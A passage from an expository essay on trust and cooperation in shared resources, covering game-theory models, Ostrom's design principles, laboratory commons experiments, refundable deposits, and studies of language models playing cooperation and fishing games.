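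- users adopt unsafe systems, if these are still worth using and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety;
- users adopt safe systems, if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

A market where users adopt and developers invest in safety can be stable under the same conditions as one where nobody adopts and developers don't invest. When nobody adopts, a developer earns no return from investing in safety and faces no penalty for failing to. A stiff penalty can therefore keep an established market safe but fail to bring users back after they have left.

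Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5. When the cost of checking was low, all developers soon became safe. Their stability results imply that this state can't last with such a low penalty, because users who never check do slightly better. When each check cost 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking because developers were behaving well, developers took advantage, and users started checking again. When each check cost 1, adoption collapsed. The breaches began when trust was high, much as defection spread in Weitz and colleagues' model when the resource was full.

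Users who check also protect those who don't, so checking is itself a public good, and each user would rather leave it to others. In other simulations, where users and developers learned by trial and error, a minority of users who kept checking was enough to keep developers acting safely at moderate costs.

Neither model includes a shared stock of trust. Each player keeps track of its current partner, and one developer's breach doesn't directly make users suspicious of another developer. The models explain why people trust and what happens when they trust too much, but the claim that trust is a commons still depends on evidence like that from the chemical firms.

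### Is trust just a belief?

A sceptic could say that "trust" is just another name for players' beliefs about each other, which game theory already includes. Even the asymmetry between losing trust and regaining it can be explained without treating trust as a stock. Suppose customers think there is an 80% chance that a firm is careful. Careful firms have an accident in 1% of years and careless firms in 20%. After one accident, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers the chance that the firm is careful to 17%. It then takes 15 years without an accident to bring it back to 80%. Ordinary learning therefore produces a pattern very like the one in the worked example.

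A model that treats trust as a shared resource can also count the same loss twice. Under grim trigger, players already stop cooperating after a defection because of what they expect from each other. Subtracting a further amount for lost trust is justified only if cooperation would be less valuable even after both players returned to it, for example because they would make smaller deals or have to check on each other.

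If there is such a reason, it doesn't matter much that the stock consists of beliefs. A belief about a whole industry can be the state in a stochastic game if past conduct changes that belief and the belief determines whether an honest firm can find customers or insurance.

Trust can also differ when beliefs are the same. Two buyers who think equally well of a seller will check at different rates if checking is harder for one of them, and Perret and colleagues would count the one who checks less as more trusting. The African survey also suggests that trust depends on more than beliefs. When Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for how trustworthy respondents thought their local government was, the estimated effect of the slave trade on trust in that government fell by slightly less than half. The rest seems to come from something people bring with them, such as a general rule of caution. But survey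 answers measure beliefs imperfectly, so beliefs may explain some of the rest too.

The objection matters more for how trust recovers. Unlike a fish stock, trust can double because of a piece of news. If investigators find that an accident had a cause that no other plant shares, confidence in the other plants could return within days, without eleven clean rounds. Barnett and King think Responsible Care worked in a similar way, with people who already knew what went on inside a plant learning less that was alarming when something went wrong there, but they didn't measure how much the firms disclosed. A rumour can also lower trust when nobody has done anything wrong. Treating trust as a stock that rises and falls only with conduct is therefore a fair approximation only where people have little other information.

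## Can players' own conduct sustain cooperation without outside rewards and penalties?

If a state breaks a mackerel catch agreement, no government will fine it, so whether the others can trust it depends partly on how they would respond. They could overfish too, as grim trigger prescribes, or create their own penalties, as the members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission did when they capped Russia's catch. An outside authority would instead support cooperation by setting rewards and penalties that apply however the players respond to each other.

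A fleet that punishes overfishing by overfishing itself loses nothing extra, because this is also its best reply to a rival that keeps defecting. But with more than two fleets, this response harms the cooperating fleets along with the culprit, and it further depletes a stock that the culprit has already reduced. A fine harms only the culprit and doesn't deplete the stock, but somebody has to identify the culprit and collect the money.

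### Who pays for the punishment?

Suppose ten fleets share a fishery and one cheats, which will cost each of the other nine 1 unit unless one of them spends 3 units on an inspection to stop it. The inspection would save the nine fleets 9 units in total, but it would save the fleet that pays for it only 1. Each would rather leave the job to another, so nobody stops the cheating. This problem is called second-order free-riding. Punishment, like restraint, is a contribution to a public good, and players can leave it to others. Fining the fleets that refuse to inspect doesn't solve the problem, since somebody has to pay for catching them too.

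One solution is to pay the inspector a bounty from the cheat's fine, which in this example would make inspecting worthwhile if it exceeded 2 units. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes game models of irrigation that she and Weissing built, in which farmers can steal water and monitors can look for thieves. The models have several equilibria, and in some, monitoring is useless or makes things worse. To keep theft in check, monitors must gain enough from catching a thief to make up for the effort of looking.

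Players can also provide the reward through their own later conduct. In the damaged fishery, one punishment let the victim overfish for a season while the culprit limited its own fishing, so the victim gained by punishing.

### Communities that govern their own commons

Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting, self-governed commons share. The particular rules varied too much to generalise, but in *Governing the Commons* she identified a set of "design principles", which her 2002 chapter lists as eight:

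- everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie;
- users' benefits are in proportion to their costs, and the rules suit local conditions;
- most users can take part in changing the rules;
- monitors, who are users themselves or answer to the users, check both the resource and people's conduct;
- penalties depend on how serious an offence is and on its context;
- users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby;
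- outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to organise;
- in larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

Ostrom reports that lasting institutions have most of these features, fragile ones only some and failed ones very few.

Monitoring conduct is especially useful when the resource can degrade, because bad weather can lower a stock just as cheating does. Rules made by the users also help. Ostrom argues that people who find the rules too burdensome and cannot change them may start cheating. Others then follow, until enforcement becomes very expensive or the system fails.

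In the most detailed comparison, Lam studied 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. After allowing for differences in terrain and other conditions, he found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, supplied more water and produced more food. Many of them used dams of mud, trees and stones, while the government's systems had modern engineering. But management wasn't assigned at random, so the agency may have taken on sites that were harder in ways the data don't capture.

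Outside enforcement can also weaken a community's own. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to replace them, so in practice anyone could take what they wanted.

Hannesson's fishing model suggested that threats work only among a fairly small number of users. The field evidence on group size is less clear. Ostrom cites a study of 37 farmer-run irrigation systems, with 7 to 300 users each, that found no relation between the number of users and performance. In a study of forests in the Indian Himalaya, small groups were less able than medium-sized ones to provide the monitoring they needed. If a guard costs the same whatever the group's size, each member of a larger group pays less.

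Degradation also affects whether users organise at all. In Ostrom's account, a user favours new rules only if the expected gain outweighs the combined burden of agreeing on them, adapting to them and monitoring them. The gain is small when the resource is plentiful or nearly gone, so self-government is most likely to begin after users notice scarcity but before the damage is too severe. If the resource declines quickly, users may agree on rules too late to save it.

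The design principles come largely from successful cases, so there is some doubt about cause and effect. Income from a healthy resource can pay for monitors, and the resource gives people a reason to attend meetings, so success may produce some of these features as well as result from them. Ostrom also says that ocean fisheries and the atmosphere come closest to the older theory, in which users can't organise themselves, although the mackerel states do meet every year.

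### Why begin with a mild penalty?

Grim trigger is the harshest punishment two fleets can threaten, but lasting communities often punish a first offence lightly. One good reason is that the offence may be a mistake. Suppose each fleet in the standard fishery accidentally overfishes in 2% of seasons. One or the other will make this mistake about once in 25 seasons, and under grim trigger the first mistake ends cooperation forever, leaving each fleet with 1 a season instead of 3. If overfishing also damages the stock, the punishment will do far more harm than the mistake.

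Now suppose that a culprit pays the other fleet 1 unit for a first offence and 3 for each later one, and that refusing to pay brings permanent mutual defection. As long as the fleets pay their fines, they average 2.98 units a season each despite the accidents. Leaving later accidents aside, a fleet that owes 3 units will pay if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means that δ is at least 0.6. The threat of grim trigger is still there, but it now applies to refusing a fine, which is hard to do by accident.

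This arrangement makes the first deliberate breach profitable, because cheating gains 2 units and the first fine takes back only 1. Cheating is unprofitable from the second offence onwards. Ostrom says a first sanction matters mainly because it shows people that somebody noticed and punished the offence. She adds that rules in the field are rarely clear, so a mild penalty also avoids punishing someone harshly for misreading one. Starting mildly is sensible if a single breach does little lasting harm, but if one breach could empty the fishery, the first penalty would have to be severe enough to deter it.

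### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested promises alone, fines alone and the two together. Ostrom's chapter gives the results and those of related experiments. In each round, eight subjects received tokens that they could invest in a shared resource or in an activity with a fixed return. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the resource. But if each subject considered only their own payoff, each would invest 8, or 64 in total. The payoffs were quadratic, so a total investment of X gives the group this share of the greatest possible gain:

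1 − ((X − 36)/36)².

At 64 tokens, the share is 39.5%. At 72 tokens, the gain is zero, and above that the group would do better to leave the resource alone.

In some treatments, subjects could pay a fee to fine another subject. The table shows the results for subjects who received 25 tokens a round.

| Treatment | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | 21% | – |
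| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | – |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, with fines adopted by vote | 93% | 90% |

Although every choice was anonymous, subjects mostly kept their promises even when nobody enforced them. They broke their agreements 25% of the time after one discussion, 13% with repeated discussions and 4% when they had voted for fines. Discussion helped even more when subjects had only 10 tokens to invest, which limited how much they could cheat. It raised the yield from 34% to 99%.

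Fines without discussion did more harm than good. Subjects imposed too many fines, although second-order free-riding should have led to too few. They mostly fined heavy users of the resource, but seem to have fined some people out of revenge for earlier fines. Discussion also did more than help subjects work out the best total investment, because when Moir told subjects that total, their behaviour changed for only one round.

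The size of the improvement is uncertain because Ostrom's 1998 paper gives baseline yields of 37% with 10 tokens and −3% with 25, rather than 34% and 21%. Groups that voted for fines may also have been more cooperative to begin with. Fear of later retaliation can't fully explain why people kept their promises, because the game had a last round and ordinary repeated-game reasoning therefore predicts no cooperation.

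The main limitation in applying these experiments to a fishery is that the resource started each round in the same condition, so overuse reduced that round's earnings but did no lasting damage. The results show that people can make and enforce agreements about a commons, but not that they would do so in time to save one that is declining.

### A fine that backfired and a code without fines

Fines can also make people behave worse. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents collected their children late. According to their 1998 draft, they recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve. Parents were fined 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. A summary by the consultancy Zviran says that late arrivals roughly doubled from about 8 a week per centre.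 Lateness didn't fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a penalty can change what people know about their situation. Before the fine, parents may have worried about what the centre would do if they kept coming late. Afterwards they knew that the consequence was a small charge, and they still knew this after the centre cancelled it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues add in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy. The fine may then have used up parents' sense of obligation as if it were a trust stock.

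The study isn't enough to conclude that fines usually backfire. The fine was small and didn't increase with repeated lateness, and the researchers followed parents for only about four weeks after the fine ended. A French city that fined late parents did not get the same result. The city involved parents in planning the fine, explained the burden that lateness put on staff, and based the amount on the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. These features resemble Ostrom's user-made rules and graduated sanctions, though we can't tell from one city which of them mattered.

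Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, began without explicit sanctions. Lenox studied 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for differences in plant size and products, and found that the programme's members improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox (2000), who examined the programme's effect on firms' environmental performance in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

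Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses how firms with poor records may be the most eager to join such programmes, members may do less than they promised, and non-members can share the benefits without effort. The first problem also makes the finding about Responsible Care harder to interpret, since members may have improved slowly because of the kind of firms they were, regardless of the programme's effect. Later research on toxic air pollution was no more encouraging, and members did worse by some measures.

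Pollution control isn't the same as accident prevention, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the programme made plants safer. But it does suggest that the smaller share-price losses Barnett and King found after the programme began are no sign that members were behaving better. A shared reputation can recover faster than the conduct it is supposed to reflect. (Voluntary commitments by AI developers raise the same problem.)

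### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, propose a penalty that players fund themselves but don't have to carry out. After each round, players may place money with a neutral intermediary, which returns it when the game ends. The first player to break the agreement loses its deposits. Paying is voluntary, but skipping a prescribed deposit counts as breaking the agreement.

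The deposits are meant for agreements with a known end, where conditional responses fail. Suppose our two fleets share the standard fishery for three seasons. Both know which season is last, so neither has a reason to cooperate in any of them.

Now suppose each fleet deposits 1.1 units after the first season and again after the second, and gets 2.2 back after the third. If either breaks the agreement, both overfish for the remaining seasons. With δ = 0.9, the choices have the following values, measured from the season in which the fleet chooses:

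| Season | Comply from now on | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.82 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 6.58 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 5.00 |

Complying is better every season. In the third, for instance, a fleet that complies gets 3 from fishing and 2.2 from the refund, while one that cheats gets 5 and no refund. Each fleet loses about 0.31 units in present value by waiting for the refund, far less than the 5.42 it would lose if both defected throughout.

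Salizzoni and colleagues prove that, in a prisoner's dilemma, the refund must be at least T − R, the gain from cheating in the last round, which is 2 units here. This minimum doesn't depend on the players' patience or the length of the game. If the refund were only 1 unit, a fleet could treat losing it as the price of cheating, much as parents seem to have treated the day-care fine.

A resource that players can exhaust may require a larger deposit. In the earlier fishing example, a fleet earned 3 by holding back and 7 by emptying the stock while its rival held back. The refund would have to be at least 4, which is more than the fleet earns in a whole season of holding back. Salizzoni and colleagues argue that deposits can work with a changing fish stock if there is a fixed limit on what a player can gain by cheating. They present this as an extension of their method and leave the general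 result for stochastic games as a conjecture.

Deposits also allow a punishment less destructive than grim trigger. In an example with eight players contributing to a public good, some players keep contributing after another defects, because their own deposits give them a reason to. The group loses less, but the required deposit is larger because the defector still benefits from their contributions.

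Taking a deposit costs the other players nothing, so it avoids second-order free-riding. But the intermediary has to see who cheated, and the players have to trust it to follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the need for commitment from the players to the intermediary.

### When conduct is enough

Without an intermediary or an outside authority, players depend on noticing breaches and responding to them. In the standard fishery, grim trigger sustains cooperation at δ = 0.5 if the other fleet notices every breach. If it notices only a fraction q of them, the threshold for δ rises to 1/(1 + q), which is 0.67 when it notices half and 0.91 when it notices one in ten.

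A slow response has a similar effect. If a fleet can cheat for k seasons before its partner reacts, the threat deters it only if δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a delay of three seasons, δ must be at least 0.79. A fleet with δ = 0.9 would still cooperate if it expected to stay in the fishery. But if it has a 15% chance of leaving after each season, and leaving frees it from punishment, its effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. It would then cooperate if its partner responded at once, but not if the response took three seasons. Stable membership therefore matters more when it takes time to discover cheating or agree on a response.

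Responding promptly to a visible breach can't undo permanent damage to a fish stock. If accidentally exceeding the agreed catch even once causes such damage, two fleets that each do so in 2% of seasons will keep the stock intact for only about 25 seasons on average, even if neither ever cheats deliberately. Punishment can't prevent this loss, so the fleets would need to set the agreed catch low enough for the stock to survive an occasional mistake.

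## What do people and language models do in experiments where the resource can collapse?

When Ostrom, Walker and Gardner let subjects fine each other, the resource was fully restored at the start of every round. In Vespa and Wilson's (2019) *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, players' choices in one round affected the payoffs available in the next. The 252 students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a low state and a high state. Mutual cooperation paid each player 100 cents in the low state and 180 in the high state, while mutual defection paid 60 and 150. After every round the game continued with probability 0.75 (δ = 0.75), and each student played 15 games with changing partners.

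Vespa and Wilson compared three rules for the state:

- it depends on conduct: a pair starts low, rises only if both cooperate and falls back only if both defect;
- it is random: a pair starts low, and from then on a coin toss picks the state each round;
- it is fixed: one coin toss picks the state for the whole game.

Each rule had an easy and a difficult version. In the difficult version, a player who defected against a cooperator in the high state earned 50 cents more than in the easy version, and the cooperator earned 50 cents less.

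Suppose the partner follows grim trigger and the game is in the high state. With these payoffs, cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds 270 cents when the state is fixed, 285 cents when it is random, and 472.5 cents when mutual defection returns the pair to the low state. In the difficult version, the gain was above the first two thresholds and below the third, so full cooperation was an equilibrium only when mutual defection could lower the state.

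Cooperation rates in the last five games followed this pattern:

| State | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 35% |
| Random | 56% | 38% |
| Depends on conduct | 63% | 61% |

In the easy version, the three rates don't differ significantly. The prospect of damage made a large difference only where cooperation was otherwise impossible to sustain. Similarly, in the standard fishery, it helped the two fleets only if they were fairly impatient. Hilbe and colleagues predicted an effect in the same direction, though their players learned by imitation and played far longer games.

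The 61% figure makes cooperation look slightly more successful than it was. Among pairs that had cooperated in the low state, both players were still cooperating in the high state by the fifth round in 53% of pairs in the easy version and only 32% in the difficult one.

Failed cooperation in the high state seems to have made students less cooperative in the low state too, which the equilibrium calculations don't predict. When the state was fixed, low-state games were identical in the easy and difficult versions. Yet late in the session, both partners opened with cooperation in 55% of low-state games in the easy version and 32% in the difficult one. This gap was absent in the students' first game and grew as they gained experience of the high state, where cooperation kept failing. When the state was random, the same thing happened within a single game. Pairs that had cooperated at first in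 the low state stopped in the high state and often didn't resume when they returned to the low state. Two fleets that expect conflict over a rich fish stock may therefore find it harder to cooperate over a poor one, even though there is less to fight over.

### Do players look at the record or only at the stock?

In these two-state games, students' choices clearly depended on past play. When the players' choices determined the state, a student who had cooperated so far kept cooperating about 96% of the time if the partner had just cooperated. If the partner had just defected, the figure was 24% in the easy version and 17% in the difficult one. Averaged over all treatments, the best history-dependent equilibrium matched 81% of choices. The best rule based on the state alone matched 62%, even though Vespa and Wilson picked it after seeing the data.

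An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017), used a game with a less bleak Markov-perfect equilibrium. Mutual defection in the high state paid 190, nearly as much as the 200 from mutual cooperation. In the equilibrium, players ignore history, cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so they cycle between the two states forever. About a fifth of the strategies the researchers estimated from the data followed this pattern. More than 60% would keep a pair in the high state through cooperation when matched with each other.

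In a later version of the game, a player's choice no longer affected the partner's payoff in the current round and could hurt the partner only through the later state. Play that ignored history became more common. This makes the first result harder to apply to fisheries, because overfishing does much of its harm in this delayed way.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) ran a laboratory version of the great fish war, a model of a shared fishery. Two players shared a stock that grew by itself, and both would have done best to let it grow before taking much. Grim trigger could support that outcome, but no equilibrium in which players respond only to the stock could. Players struggled to cooperate even when they had a lot to gain from it. The most common behaviour fitted an equilibrium based on the stock alone, although fewer people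 played this way as the incentives to cooperate rose.

How people play seems to depend on how complicated the resource is. Vespa and Wilson suggest that state-only play may become more common as the number of states grows. A likely reason is that retaliation requires a shared idea of what counts as a breach. With two states and two actions, a breach is obvious. When the stock can take dozens of values and the right catch is different at each, a large catch may be cheating or an honest judgment of what the stock can bear. Vespa suggests a related reason, which is that players are less sure what their partner will do next when the game keeps changing.

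People can also do worse when damage lasts, if they fail to anticipate it. In *An Experimental Study of Time-Independent and Time-Dependent Externalities in the Commons*, Herr, Gardner and Walker (1997) had subjects pump simulated groundwater. Heavy pumping raised everyone's costs for only that round in one design, but for later rounds too in the other, because the water table stayed lower. Subjects earned significantly less in the second design, partly because some ignored their own future costs. Their heavy pumping may have given more far-sighted players a reason to pump early too.

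The initial stock and the rate of regrowth also matter. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs harvested continuously rather than in rounds. Different pairs settled at different stock levels, and some simple rules of thumb did about as well as the best equilibrium. People's use of aggressive strategies depended on the initial stock, so a healthy stock at the start may help keep it healthy. In the model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, a resource that regrows fast enough poses no dilemma, because players preserve it out of self-interest. In the laboratory, fast regrowth was necessary but not sufficient to sustain the resource. It also mattered whether a group had enough members who had been willing to follow a costly rule in a task before the game.

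### Why a known cliff helps

The most direct test of what people do when faced with disaster uses a target and a possible loss instead of a resource that regrows. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account reached 120 euros by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability the group knew from the start.

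| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Expected money if nobody pays | Money left after a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The second and third columns are calculated from the rules. Failure in the last two rows is easy to explain, because paying gained the group nothing on average or left it worse off. More surprisingly, half the groups in the first row failed even though each player stood to be five times better off if all paid their share. Players who pay early can't be sure that the others will make up the rest, and those who wait can hope that somebody else will.

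Everyone in that experiment knew where the threshold was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't. Groups of ten had to reduce simulated emissions enough to avoid a large loss. Most groups avoided the loss when the threshold was fixed at 150 units, but when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions fell so far short that the loss was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

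A simplified example shows why. Ten players each lose 20 if the group's contributions fall below a threshold, and each unit contributed costs its giver 1. Suppose they know that the threshold is 100 and each plans to give 10. A player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 20. Nobody wants to do that, so if the players expect each other to pay, they pay. (If they expect nobody to pay, they don't. The known cliff turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of coordination, and groups can still fail at that.)

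If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by at most one in a hundred, which is worth 0.2 to the player who gives it and 2 to the group. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, because each player does best by giving nothing whatever the others do. Disaster is then certain, although 15 units from each player would have prevented it. With a range of width w, a unit is worth 20/w to its giver, so players have a reason to give only if the range is narrower than 20. Uncertainty about the loss doesn't have this effect. If the loss might be 10 or 30 instead of 20, a player who holds back the crucial unit still loses 20 on average.

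The example implies a fairly sharp dividing line, and Barrett and Dannenberg found something like it when they varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide. Research that narrows the range slightly may therefore have no effect on cooperation unless it crosses that line, in which case the effect may be large.

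Uncertainty about where the resource collapses does harm when several people share the burden of avoiding collapse. A wide range of possible collapse points then discourages contributions, because each one reduces the risk only a little. A single owner of the resource in the example would instead stay well clear of the whole range, as a cautious person might.

In *Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success*, Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016) had small groups harvest a renewable resource whose stock grew and shrank. Group members could talk to each other. In one treatment, the resource grew back much more slowly once the stock dropped below a critical level. Groups facing this threat were less likely to overexploit the resource than groups without it. The researchers attribute the difference largely to better communication, because the threat led people to share what they understood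 about the resource and to commit more firmly to a plan. This effect would be hard to predict from the payoffs alone, and it is one reason to be careful about experiments in which the subjects can't talk.

### Leaving something for people who can't pay you back

Conditional cooperation requires that people harmed by a defection can respond to it later. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which they could not. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five, but the first group gained nothing by holding back. If they took more, later groups got nothing.

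Most people held back anyway, but a minority of heavy users was enough to destroy the pool nearly every time. Four people who take 10 each can't save the pool if the fifth takes 20.

The pool did far better when the group voted and everyone received the median of the five proposals, which let three restrained members overrule the other two. Hauser and colleagues think voting also helped by reassuring people who were willing to hold back only if doing so wasn't pointless. Voting did not protect the pool when some members were still free to take what they liked.

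Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game*, used the same refill rule with pairs, so that the players themselves could benefit from restraint. Among their 116 participants, the expectation of meeting again played a role in cooperation, as repeated-game theory predicts. Being seen by the other player and a fondness for nature also played a role.

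### Language models sharing a stock

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which language models manage a resource. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake with up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tonnes are left. A run lasts at most 12 months. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

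Most models collapsed the resource in nearly every run, and the best, GPT-4o, sustained it in just over half. A shrewd, self-interested agent would have had little reason to overfish. If five fishers each take 10 tonnes a month, they leave 50 tonnes, which grow back to 100, so each lands 120 tonnes in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. Prompting the models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last considerably longer, as did the monthly discussion.

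*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt about everyone doing the same, while small ones failed without it. The study also tested newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and a mixed population, in which stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

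All of these models are now old. Some fished the lake dry because they couldn't foresee the result, and their failures are poor evidence about systems that can plan over many hours of work. A model that understands the lake perfectly still faces the fish war's incentive to overfish, but in GovSim that incentive is weak until the last few months. A harder test would make overfishing profitable even for a fisher who foresees its consequences.

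### Language models when the payoffs stay fixed

More recent work mostly uses games without a resource that can degrade. It is evidence about how models respond to each other, but not about whether they would save a declining resource.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four such games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by naming one slightly below the other's. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two settings of Gemini 3 Flash and the much older GPT-4o, and each was told to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length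 first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added one of four arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved, in one version together with the records of *their* partners. The other two arrangements let players bind themselves:

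- A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that delegating is safe.
- A contract moves points between the players depending on what they do. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 and cheating on a cooperator pays 3. If a player who cheats on a cooperator owes the victim 2 points, cheating pays only 1, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0.

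The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After better earners spread |
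|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these arrangements can support full cooperation (the simpler form of reputation by a somewhat weaker standard), but universal defection is also an equilibrium under each. The differences in results therefore come from which equilibrium the models find. Contracts and mediators seem to make the cooperative equilibrium easier to find because they change the decision the player faces, whereas under repetition the player has to trust the partner to reciprocate. Contracts and mediators also need someone to carry out their terms, and the experiment provided that for free. Without such an enforcer, developers or states would have only the arrangements in the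 first half of the table.

Reputation was surprisingly bad at sustaining cooperation, and more information made it worse. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible rule of reciprocity. When the game was repeated, changing the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation. That alone is consistent with rational play, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma when the chance is only 0.5. But in the human experiments pooled by Dal Bó and Fréchette, people cooperated more when they expected the game to last longer.

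The last column is encouraging, but it only shows what happens if users keep switching to whichever of six models earns most. It doesn't include a new model that has learned to exploit the arrangement. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages across combinations are more reliable than the result for any one of them.

### When remembering more leads to less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same four kinds of game but varied the models' memory from 0 to 80 rounds. It tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and were prompted to maximise their long-run total.

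In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the players cooperated at least 95% of the time however much they could see. In the other 18, cooperation typically peaked with a short memory and then declined. The worst falls were steep:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
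| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

The theory of repeated games doesn't require this, because a player who can see 80 rounds can ignore 78 of them and use any strategy that worked with a shorter record. Liu and colleagues argue that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds and leads to more defection and retaliation. The result is a little like grim trigger when players make mistakes, except that no player chose it as a threat.

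Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt equally long but replacing the real record with an invented one full of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so length alone was not the cause. Making the models answer without reasoning first also often reduced the decline. In a third test, they trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, which raised its cooperation at 80 rounds by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games. However, the model may simply have learned to cooperate, because 98% of the forward-looking examples they collected ended in cooperation. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final move, and acknowledge that this reduces the problem without removing it.

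If the finding holds for stronger models, it would matter more with a stock that can degrade than in these games, because the fish may be gone before the players start cooperating again. But seeing the stock shrink might lead the models to think ahead, just as it led the groups in Lindahl and colleagues' experiment to talk. Games with fixed payoffs can't show which would happen.

### From the laboratory to larger stakes

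The students in Vespa and Wilson's 2019 experiment took home about 19 dollars each, and with a continuation probability of 0.75, their games counted for four rounds on average. Players in such games don't risk their livelihoods or answer to voters or shareholders. Higher stakes could make cooperation more or less likely, since they raise both the loss from a collapse and the gain from cheating.

Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015), in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game*, had 16 experienced recreational fishers catch real fish in groups of four over four one-hour periods. The more a group caught in one period, the fewer fish it could take in later ones, and the game ended if the stock ran out. The researchers found no sign of cooperation. Sixteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is evidence against the idea that experience with a resource is enough to make people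 conserve it.

Comparisons between treatments generalize better than the rates themselves. There is no reason to expect 61% cooperation among fishing fleets or 50% success against a climate threshold. People cooperate more when their own conduct decides the next state, and contribute less when they don't know where the threshold is. These claims are about incentives, have some theory behind them, and don't depend on the exact payoffs.

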